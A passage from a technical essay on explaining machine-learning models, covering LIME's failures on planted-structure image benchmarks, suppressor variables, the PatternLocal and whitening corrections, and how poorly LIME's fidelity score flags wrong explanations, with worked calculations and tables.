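Exclusive-or can't be the main cause of LIME's failure, because LIME failed on the linear images too. The researchers suspect the size of the images. They ran LIME at Captum's default settings, which give each pixel its own coefficient. LIME must then fit 4,097 numbers for a 64 × 64 image, including the intercept, compared with 65 for an 8 × 8 image. It can't determine all 4,097 from a smaller sample of perturbed images, even if the network is linear.

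With enough samples, LIME should find the shapes in the exclusive-or images. Suppose the black box adds up the pixel values in each shape and multiplies the two totals. LIME replaces about half the pixels with 0, which halves each total on average but rarely changes its sign. If all perturbed images have equal weight, the coefficient of a pixel in the T is its value times half the total for the L. Every coefficient is halved in this way, which doesn't affect the three measures because none of them depends on overall size. In the exclusive-or on tabular inputs, by contrast, LIME's perturbations moved features across their thresholds, and the opposite effects nearly cancelled.

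The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of exclusive-or, because the shapes are stronger in the exclusive-or images than in the linear ones. On a white background, a shape shifts each of its pixels by about 0.31 standard deviations of the noise in the exclusive-or images and by about 0.12 in the linear ones. These are new calculations that ignore a slight blur at the shapes' edges. A fair comparison would need equally strong shapes in both sets of images.

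Most explainers did worse on correlated backgrounds than on white-noise ones. The Laplace filter beat nearly all of them on the exclusive-or images with correlated backgrounds. It responds to abrupt changes in brightness, and on a blurred background the shapes' edges are the most abrupt. Its success shows that the shapes are easy to find in those images without using the network.

### Suppressor variables

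The researchers attribute the drop on correlated backgrounds to suppressor variables, features that have no relation to the class by themselves but help a model cancel noise in other features. For example, a model might detect epilepsy from activity in one brain region and use a probe in an unaffected region to subtract electrical noise.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) reduce this to two features, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where the class z is +1 or −1 and η is noise. x₂ is unrelated to the class, but subtracting it from x₁ gives z exactly. If z = 1 and η = 0.8, the features are 1.8 and 0.8, and their difference is 1.

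The problem remains if the noise in the two features is only partly shared. If each feature's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.8, the best classifier uses the sign of x₁ − 0.8x₂.

| Features used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| x₂ alone | 50% |
| x₁ alone | 84% |
| x₁ − 0.8x₂ | 95% |

Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives 0.78 for x₁ and −0.62 for x₂. An unbinned linear surrogate matches this linear model exactly (R² = 1), yet 44% of the total absolute weight is on x₂, which is independent of the class.

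The blurred backgrounds create the same situation in the images. Background pixels five pixels apart have a correlation of about 0.94, so a pixel just outside a shape contains nearly the same noise as one inside it. Averaging the pixels in each shape and comparing the signs of the two averages would give the right class for only about 54% of the exclusive-or images, because smooth noise doesn't average out. The networks were right on essentially all of them, so they must have cancelled the noise. The simplest way to do that is to subtract nearby background pixels.

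### False about the data, true about the model

The weight on x₂ is an error only if the explanation is supposed to describe the data rather than the model. XAI-TRIS uses the data as its standard, so it counts the weight as a false positive. But raising x₂ by 1 lowers the model's output by 0.62, so an explanation that left out x₂ would misdescribe the model. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), whose benchmarking platform *EXACT* includes XAI-TRIS, say that the models in such a test should ideally learn only the class patterns, but acknowledge that trained models also use suppressors.

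Each standard suits a different purpose. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without changing the real-world outcome. The weight on x₂ would therefore mislead someone looking for the cause of a disease or a way to prevent it. But an engineer responsible for the model needs to know about that weight, because if the second sensor started to pick up unrelated noise of the same strength, accuracy would fall from 95% to 78%, which is worse than using x₁ alone.

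A weight on x₂ also doesn't show that the model has learned a shortcut, such as recognising a class by a watermark that happens to appear with it. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that attributions alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. It adds that a model trained to cancel a disturbance doesn't necessarily do worse on data without that disturbance. For example, the classifier above would always be right if the noise disappeared from both sensors.

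Exclusive-or exposes a difficulty with the data standard itself. XAI-TRIS counts a pixel as important if it is statistically associated with the class or if the construction of the images links it to the class. In the exclusive-or images, a pixel in the T is equally likely to be brighter or darker in either class, so by itself it has no association with the class and counts only under the second condition. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes suppressors as features that depend on the target once other features are known, which is also true of the pixels in the T.

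A purely statistical test on single pixels would therefore reject the planted shapes along with the suppressors. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a causal definition instead. In the two-feature example, the class and the noise both influence x₁, and x₂ is connected to the class only through this shared effect. The paper also stresses that interacting features can carry information that none of them carries alone.

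### Correcting the surrogate's weights

As a remedy for linear models, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the covariance of x₂ with x₁ − 0.8x₂ is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the method assigns the suppressor no importance. Applied directly to an exclusive-or, it would also assign no importance to the shapes, because no single pixel in them covaries with the output.

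PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) introduced in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, applies the correction to a local surrogate:

1. It fits a linear surrogate around the explained input with LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method.
2. It runs the surrogate on real training examples instead of perturbed inputs, and gives more weight to the examples closest to the explained input.
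3. It regresses each feature on the surrogate's output, ỹ, and uses the resulting coefficient as the feature's new weight.

With a ridge penalty λ and centred features, the new weight is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The regression uses the surrogate's output rather than the true labels because the explanation is still supposed to describe the model.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with an exclusive-or with a suppressor, x₃. Three independent Gaussian variables, s₁, s₂ and d, produce the features x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The black box is a smooth version of the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which cancels d. At s₁ = 1, s₂ = −1 and d = 0, its slopes with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are in the ratio −1 : 1 : 2, so the suppressor has the largest slope.

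They derive a corrected weight of exactly zero for x₃ and state that this holds for any kernel that depends only on distance. But the derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set, which a kernel changes. The table gives a new calculation for a Gaussian kernel, where all three variables have a standard deviation of 1.

| Kernel width | Weights for x₁, x₂ and x₃, scaled so that the first is −1 |
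| --- | --- |
| close to 0 | −1, 1, 2 |
| 0.5 | −1, 1, 1.6 |
| 1 | −1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | −1, 1, 0.2 |
| unlimited | −1, 1, 0 |

With a narrow kernel, the correction leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged, because the features no longer vary together very close to the explained input. The correction therefore needs a wide kernel, even though the surrogate may need a narrow one. PatternLocal allows a separate bandwidth for each, which solves the problem as long as the noise has the same structure everywhere.

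### The correction on the exclusive-or images

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the 64 × 64 images with perceptrons that were at least 90% accurate. On the exclusive-or images, PatternLocal had clearly lower errors than LIME, five gradient-based explainers and both edge filters. For moving shapes on correlated backgrounds, it did no better than the edge filters and sometimes did worse.

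In another experiment, the background of 8 × 8 exclusive-or images changed gradually from white to correlated noise, with α fixed at 0.2. Every other method got worse as the correlation increased, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that the correction removes suppressors.

However, removing suppressors can't explain the whole advantage. In the example maps, PatternLocal's improvement was clearest on white backgrounds, which contain no suppressors. The correction also uses the training images, where the pixels of each shape brighten and darken together, so it strengthens the shapes regardless of the surrogate's results.

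This effect can be large. Suppose the surrogate's weights are random numbers that contain no information about the network, the background is white, α is 0.2, and the correction uses all the training images equally. By a new calculation, the correction then raises the share of weight on the two shapes from 12.5% to about half. Running PatternLocal on random weights would show how much of its score comes from the data alone, but Gjølbye and colleagues don't report such a control.

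The tuning also helps PatternLocal. Each method's settings were chosen by comparing its explanations with the pixels known to matter in validation images, information that someone explaining a real model doesn't have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several of the other methods had none.

On a more realistic task, the ranking depended on how they scored the explanations. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish regular from irregular artificial lesions in brain scans, then applied LIME and PatternLocal to patches of similar pixels. Each table cell gives the earth mover's distance and the share of weight outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

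| Explainer | All weights | Only weights above 0.9 of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | 0.166, 97% | 0.102, 83% |
| LIME | 0.171, 97% | 0.196, 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101, 89% | 0.166, 54% |

With all weights, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and had larger errors than every gradient method and edge filter in the test. With only the highest weights, it had the smallest distance, but 83% of that weight was still outside the lesions. Part of this spillover is unavoidable because the patches don't follow the lesions' outlines.

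PatternLocal also requires representative training data near the explained input and features that mean the same thing in every example. Brain scans in a standard position meet the second condition, but ordinary photographs usually don't, since the same pixel may show a face in one and the sky in another.

### Removing the correlations before training

Another approach is to transform the data to remove correlations between features before training the network. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried five such transformations on the 8 × 8 images with 16 explainers, including LIME. Averaged over all explainers and scenarios, the best three transformations brought precision on correlated backgrounds nearly up to its level on white ones, but the improvement varied between explainers.

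In the two-feature example, four of the five transformations left a non-zero weight on the suppressor. The exception was partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict linearly. It was among the least effective on the images, and the researchers point out that its success with two features doesn't extend to more. Even with two features, the model still uses the suppressor, x₂. With a correlation of 0.8, partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is already the best classifier, so the second feature gets no weight although the first now contains x₂.

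## How well a low fidelity score warns of a wrong explanation

Outside a test, practitioners have no known answer to compare an explanation with, so they rely on the fidelity score. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos take high fidelity as a sign of a trustworthy explanation. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018), a practical guide to explanation methods, tells users always to check a measure of fit such as R². Used this way, the score is an alarm, and the user distrusts an explanation if its score falls below some threshold. There are four possible outcomes, because the explanation can be right or wrong whether or not the alarm goes off.

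| | Explanation is wrong | Explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score below the threshold | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Score above the threshold | Missed failure | Correct pass |

A low fidelity score is a useful warning only if it occurs more often for wrong explanations than for right ones. Planted structures make it possible to check this.

### Seven explanations under the same settings

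The table below shows results from tabular LIME on black boxes with two features, using quartile bins and the bandwidth that Garreau and von Luxburg give as the default (ν² = 1.5). The explained input is in the top quartile of both features, except in the last row. In each row, the two features have equal coefficients. The correct coefficient is the average fall in output when one feature leaves its bin and the other stays in its bin. A step is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, and exclusive-or takes the values +1 and −1. All the numbers are new, unpublished calculations.

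| Black box | LIME's coefficient | Right value | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive-or, thresholds at the medians | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.006 |
| Exclusive-or, thresholds at the upper quartiles | −0.73 | 2.00 | 0.24 |
| AND of two median steps | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Sum of two median steps | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Product x₁x₂, data uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Sum x₁ + x₂, same data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
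| Sum x₁ + x₂, input in the third quartiles | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Here is the arithmetic for the AND row:

1. Leaving a bin multiplies a perturbed input's weight by w = exp(−1/3) = 0.717. The weighted share of perturbed inputs that stay in x's bin on a given feature is 1/(1 + 3w) = 0.3175, so each column of zeros and ones has variance 0.3175 × 0.6825 = 0.2167.
2. A feature is above its median in x's bin and in one of the other three. Its weighted chance of being above is (1 + w)/(1 + 3w) = 0.545.
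3. If the first feature stays in its bin, the output averages 0.545. If it leaves, it is above its median a third of the time, so the output averages 0.182. The coefficient is the difference, 0.363.
4. The two columns together account for a variance of 2 × 0.363² × 0.2167 = 0.0572.
5. The output is 1 for a share of 0.545² = 0.297 of the weighted inputs, so its variance is 0.297 × 0.703 = 0.2088.
6. R² is 0.0572/0.2088 = 0.27.

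An explanation counts as wrong here if its coefficients are off by more than a third. Flagging fidelity scores below 0.5 correctly identifies the explanations of both exclusive-ors and the AND as wrong, but it also flags two correct explanations, those of the sum of steps and the linear model in the third quartiles. It does not flag the wrong explanation of the product, and it correctly leaves the linear model in the top quartiles unflagged.

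Lowering the threshold to 0.05 removes the false alarms, but the only failure it still catches is the exclusive-or at the medians. No threshold separates right from wrong here, because a correct explanation scores 0.08 and one with the wrong signs scores 0.24. (At the narrower bandwidth in LIME's source code, no score changes by more than 0.06 and the order stays the same.)

These seven rows are hand-picked, so they can't show how often each outcome would occur in practice. But for a given black box, we can work out the score for every possible input. Two features with four bins each make 16 cells, which uniform data fill equally.

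| Position of the input | Cells | R² for x₁ + x₂ | R² for x₁x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer quartile on both features | 4 | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| Outer on one, inner on the other | 8 | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Inner quartile on both | 4 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags 75% of the explanations of the linear model, all of them correct, and 75% of the explanations of the product, whose coefficients range from 0.6 to 3.7 times the right value. A flag therefore doesn't help the user determine which of the two models is being explained. The score depends much more on the input's position than on whether the features interact.

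### Why linear models score badly

The surrogate for x₁ + x₂ scores 0.08 in the third quartiles, even though its coefficients are exactly right. The score is low because binning discards information. For each feature, the surrogate receives a 1 if the value is in the third quartile and a 0 otherwise, so it can't distinguish the bottom quartile from the top one, although the output differs greatly between them. Differences among the three other bins make up 87% of the output's variance, and no function of the zeros and ones could reproduce them.

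Garreau and von Luxburg proved a related result in 2020, in *Explaining the Explainer*. They considered a linear black box f with slopes aⱼ, perturbed inputs drawn from a Gaussian, weights based on actual distance, and no penalty. They measured the surrogate's error at the explained input ξ itself, rather than an R². With many samples, the surrogate's prediction at ξ approaches

f(μ̃) − Σⱼ aⱼθⱼ/αⱼ

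where μ̃ is the centre of the weighted samples, αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in ξ's bin on feature j, and θⱼ depends on the height of the bell curve at that bin's two edges.

The formula becomes clearer after a rearrangement. For each feature, μ̃ⱼ − θⱼ/αⱼ is the average value of the weighted samples that stay in ξ's bin. The surrogate therefore predicts the black box's output at the average point of ξ's cell, and its error is

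Σⱼ aⱼ × (average of feature j in ξ's bin − ξⱼ)

This is zero only if ξ is at that average point or the differences cancel. Taking more samples doesn't bring it to zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on 10x₁ − 10x₂, the errors clustered around the predicted nonzero value.

The default version of LIME has the same problem. If f rises by 3 for each unit of a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1, the surrogate predicts 3 × 0.625 = 1.875 for every input in the third quartile. The true output is 1.53 when the feature is 0.51 and 2.22 when it is 0.74.

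Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the local error can serve as a hint about how reliable an explanation is. Their own theorem counts against this for linear models, because it also shows that each coefficient is proportional to the true slope. The error mostly reflects how far the input is from the middle of its cell. (The coefficients aren't beyond criticism either, since the factor of proportionality differs between features and can be zero at an unlucky bandwidth.)

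### High scores on misleading explanations

Several of the planted structures in earlier sections produced missed failures:

| Case | Score | What the explanation gets wrong or leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of two features at (2, 2) | 0.97 | Predicts −4 if both are set to 0, when the output is 0 |
| Exclusive-or on two bits, narrow kernel | 0.90 | Predicts a fall of 3.62 if both flip, when nothing changes |
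| Curved boundary of a support vector classifier | 0.90 agreement | Misses the boundary in the middle of the plot |
| Weight of x switched by c | 0.83 | Gives 4 and 2, when the reference values are 6 and 0 |
| Formula that switches at X₁₀ = 0, explained at X₁₀ = 2 | almost 1 | Gives no sign that other coefficients apply below 0 |

Except for the switched weight, the errors concern inputs that make up little of the weighted sample, so they barely affect the fidelity score, even if the user wants to know about those inputs.

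### How the score depends on the sampler and the surrogate

A fidelity score depends on the black box, the sampler and the surrogate. Changing the sampler or the surrogate can move the score from near 0 to 1 while the black box stays the same. The linear model scores 0.08 with quartile bins and 1.00 without them. For the product at (2, 2), widening the spread of the samples lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.67 without changing either slope.

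The score also depends on the samples used to calculate it. LIME calculates R² on its own samples, which may be centred far from the explained input. On the two moons dataset, Laugel and colleagues found that LIME's fidelity was lower close to the input than over a wider area.

In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene varied both the surrogate model and the distribution of the perturbed inputs. They trained four classifiers to recognise attacks in records of network traffic, then explained one randomly chosen record from each of three classes. They tried ridge regression, a decision tree and a random forest as surrogates, each with five distributions, and ran every combination 30 times with 5,000 perturbed inputs.

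With Gaussian sampling and XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) as the black box, the ridge surrogate had an R² of 0.047, while the decision-tree surrogate had one of about 1.000. The decision-tree surrogate also scored about 1.000 for the other three classifiers, and when the samples came from beta or gamma distributions. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene conclude that tree surrogates give more faithful explanations, but they didn't compare any explanation with a known answer.

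A tree surrogate can get a perfect fidelity score without finding any structure. Without a depth limit, a regression tree can keep splitting until each of the 5,000 perturbed inputs has its own leaf. It then reproduces every output exactly, even if the outputs are random. The paper reports no depth limit for the surrogate trees and mentions no separate samples for scoring, so memorisation may account for some of the scores near 1.

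The repeated runs also show that explanations can differ even when their fidelity scores are near perfect. When the surrogate and the black box were both decision trees and the sampling was Gaussian, the top ten features in different runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.71 (the number of features two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either). At that similarity, runs that reproduced the black box almost perfectly still disagreed on about two of the ten features. The disagreement may be harmless if those features had almost no importance, which the similarity score doesn't measure.

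### Published comparisons with a known answer

The obvious experiment is to explain many predictions of a black box with planted structure and plot each explanation's R² against its error. No published study appears to have done this for LIME, but several have run similar experiments.

*s-LIME* tests explanations of logistic regressions and decision trees, whose important features are known. It compares each sampler's average fidelity score, at that sampler's best bandwidth, with the share of those features that its explanations found.

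| Data and black box | LIME: R² | LIME: features found | s-LIME: R² | s-LIME: features found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.99 | 88% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Diabetes, decision tree | 0.46 | 94% | 0.46 | 95% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.42 | 52% | 1.00 | 100% |
| COMPAS, decision tree | 0.36 | 65% | 0.34 | 66% |

For the same black box, the score and the explanation tend to improve together. On COMPAS, replacing LIME's sampler raised both the R² of the logistic regression and the share of features found to 100%. On the light curves of stars, explanations best covered the important parts of the curve at the bandwidth with the highest R². These results support the paper's conclusion that R² is a good guide for choosing a neighbourhood.

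These results don't support using a fixed fidelity threshold for different black boxes. LIME found more of the important features for the diabetes tree, where its R² was 0.46, than for the diabetes logistic regression, where its R² was 0.99. Two explanations with similar R² scores, 0.46 and 0.42, included 94% and 52% of the important features. Finding the right features is also an easier test than giving them the right weights.

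The 2018 guide has a small example with individual scores. Its data follow the formula x₁x₄ + |x₈|x₉² plus noise, with other columns that have no effect. The black box is a gradient-boosted model trained on these data. The guide explains three predictions with a lasso surrogate:

| Prediction explained | Black box | Surrogate | R² | Irrelevant feature x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th percentile | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 | Small contribution |
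| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 | Fairly large contribution |
| 90th percentile | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 | Largest contribution of all |

In this case a low score does warn of a wrong explanation, since the lower the score, the more weight the explanation puts on x₂, a feature that plays no part in the formula. But the trained model may have used x₂. In the guide, Shapley values computed from the model's trees also gave x₂ a relatively high contribution at the median, though only a small one at the 90th percentile. So the explanation at the median may be partly right about the model, while the one at the 90th percentile is probably wrong.

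Two measures of fidelity also disagree about which explanation is worst in this example. R² is lowest at the 90th percentile, but the surrogate's prediction for the explained input is furthest off at the median, by 0.17 compared with 0.04. Three predictions from one model are too few to show how reliably either measure warns of a wrong explanation.

In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang collected half the data needed for the missing experiment. They distinguish external fidelity, which concerns a model's outputs, from internal fidelity, which concerns how the model reaches them. To measure internal fidelity, they used small ReLU networks, which are exactly linear within separate regions of the input space. Software can extract the linear formula for each input, which gives an exact ranking of the features.

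Sun and colleagues compared this ranking with LIME's for 50 loan applicants. Agreement fell steadily as the number of linear pieces in the network rose. With 634 pieces, an average of 13% of LIME's top five features were in the right position. They don't report LIME's R² for these explanations, so we can't tell whether a low score would have warned the user.

They also tested models known to be additive. On aquatic toxicity data, the rank correlation between LIME's ranking and the exact one was −0.04 for a generalised additive model and 0.998 for a ReLU network. Interactions can't have caused the disagreement on the additive model, so a check that detects only interactions would have missed it. KernelSHAP had a correlation of −0.01 on the same model, so a difference in how the methods define importance may be partly responsible.

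### Fidelity to the model and accuracy on the data

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, criticises fidelity scores on different grounds. He trained a neural network on a data set, fitted one linear surrogate to its outputs over all the data, and called the resulting R² the network's linearity score. For comparison, he fitted a linear model directly to the data. His surrogates are global, so his results don't directly test LIME.

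| Data | Linearity score | Network, R² on the true values | Surrogate, R² on the true values | Linear model fitted to the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y = x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

On the curve, the low score correctly indicates a wrong explanation. The function is symmetric around zero over the range tested, so the best straight line is flat and captures almost none of the curve's shape. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced the network well but predicted actual costs less accurately than the simple linear model.

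The insurance result is a missed failure only if the surrogate is supposed to explain costs. With a fidelity score of 0.92, the surrogate describes the network accurately. Eshbaugh makes this distinction and warns people who use a faithful surrogate to draw conclusions about the data.

The size of the gap is also surprising. If he fitted and scored all three models on the same data by least squares, the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that about 85% of the network's squared error followed a constant or linear pattern. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. That seems unlikely, so some of the gap may come from different samples or from how he trained the models.

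In another experiment, he trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of incomes and tested it on the rest. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle group and the top tenth. But the surrogate's typical prediction error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 smaller in the top tenth, so the score didn't indicate which model predicted better.

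Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found a similar gap between outputs and reasons in language models. They tested whether one language model can stand in for another, so their surrogates are not linear fits. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, and the researchers measured how each model's answer shifted when they removed one sentence at a time. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their answers but only 0.45 between the effects of removing sentences. Every pair had a lower squared correlation for the effects than for the answers.

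Part of the agreement on answers came from the questions themselves. For one pair, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but when the questions were grouped by correct answer, it was 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. A local R² can similarly be high when one large contrast in the sample dominates the total variation.

### Comparing the score with a linear control

A fidelity score is more useful when compared with a baseline for a good score at the same input. To find that baseline, an analyst can replace the black box with a linear function, keep the same perturbed inputs, bins and kernel, and recalculate R². In the third quartiles of the uniform data, the linear control scores only 0.08, so a black box that scores 0.07 there is close to the baseline.

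This removes most of the effect of position. The product x₁x₂ scores 0.55 in the top quartiles and 0.07 in the third, but each score is 87% of the control's score in the same place.

However, the control doesn't account for the shape of the black box. In the top quartiles, the sum of steps is explained correctly but gets only 62% of the control's score, less than the product does. In the third quartiles, the AND's coefficients are little more than half the right size, yet it still scores 0.27, more than three times the control's score. The control can show that a low score is no cause for concern, but an explanation that matches it may still be wrong.

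### Adding an interaction term

The 2018 guide notes that a poor fit often indicates strong nonlinearity or interactions, and recommends adding manually constructed interactions to the surrogate. For tabular LIME, the simplest interaction term is a column that is 1 only when both features are in the same bins as x. The analyst adds it to the regression and checks whether R² rises, which requires no new queries because the perturbed inputs and their outputs are already available.

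The table gives the result of this check for each of the seven explanations, and shows how the coefficients change when the bandwidth narrows from the default of about 1.22 to 0.5. At 0.5, the ridge penalty still changes the coefficients by only about 1%. These calculations are also new.

| Black box | R² without and with the interaction term | Coefficient at ν = 1.22 and at ν = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
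| Exclusive-or, medians | 0.006, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.82 |
| Exclusive-or, upper quartiles | 0.24, 1.00 | −0.73, 0.84 |
| AND | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.36, 0.54 |
| Sum of steps | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Product | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.37 |
| Linear, top quartiles | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Linear, third quartiles | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.17, 0.17 |

The change in R² separates the wrong explanations from the right ones, which the level of R² couldn't do. Adding the extra term improves R² for all four black boxes with interactions and for none of the three additive ones. The exclusive-or at the medians scores only 0.15 with the extra term, so an analyst who saw only that score would miss how much the term had helped.

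The check also works with more features. In the ten-feature version of the exclusive-or, LIME's coefficients for the two relevant features were indistinguishable from sampling noise, but adding the interaction between those features raised R² by 0.12. With 5,000 samples, the largest increase expected by chance among the 45 possible pairs is only about 0.001.

When the features aren't binned, adding an interaction term to the surrogate can distinguish two functions that LIME's usual output can't. The product x₁x₂ and the additive function h from the section on exact calculations have the same slopes, intercept and R² at (2, 2). Adding the product of the two features' deviations from 2 raises R² from 0.97 to 1.00 for x₁x₂ but leaves it at 0.97 for h. The increase of 0.03 accounts for everything the linear surrogate left unexplained, so the gain should be judged against that surrogate's error.

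Terms for pairs of features don't detect every structure. For the parity of three features, each thresholded at its median, adding a term for any one pair raises R² by only about 0.0005, which is hard to tell from chance, while adding a term for all three raises it by 0.05. But ten features have 120 triples, and the number grows quickly as features are added.

### Varying the bandwidth

With bins, the coefficients of an additive black box don't depend on the bandwidth, so a change in them reveals an interaction. In the table, the coefficients of all four interacting black boxes change, and the exclusive-or at the upper quartiles switches to the correct sign. The analyst has to compare coefficients rather than scores, because R² for the linear model in the top quartiles rises from 0.63 to 0.77 over the same range of bandwidths even though its coefficients stay the same.

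With more features, the bandwidth can't be set as low, because too few perturbed inputs would keep any weight. For the ten-feature exclusive-or, a bandwidth of 1 still works. It raises the coefficients of the two relevant features from 0.02 at the default to about 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.04. The interaction term gives a much clearer signal from the same number of samples.

The test doesn't work for surrogates without bins, because the product's slopes at (2, 2) are the same at every width, while an additive curve's slopes can change with width.

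### Testing joint changes directly

The most direct check is the one suggested earlier for Boolean formulas, which is to query the black box and see whether a joint change equals the sum of the single ones. It works for numerical features too. Take the two functions at (2, 2) again, and set the features to 0:

| Function | Change from x₁ alone | Change from x₂ alone | Sum | Actual joint change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
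| x₁x₂ | −4 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| h | −2 | −6 | −8 | −8 |

Testing every pair of d features takes 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 queries, which is 56 for ten features and 5,051 for a hundred. The count for a hundred features is about the number of queries LIME uses for one explanation.

The result holds only for the changes the analyst tried. A small step that doesn't cross a threshold will not reveal an exclusive-or. An AND of three inputs, explained where all three are false, passes the test on every pair, because the output changes only when all three become true. A user who has a particular combination of changes in mind should therefore test that combination with a single query to the black box.
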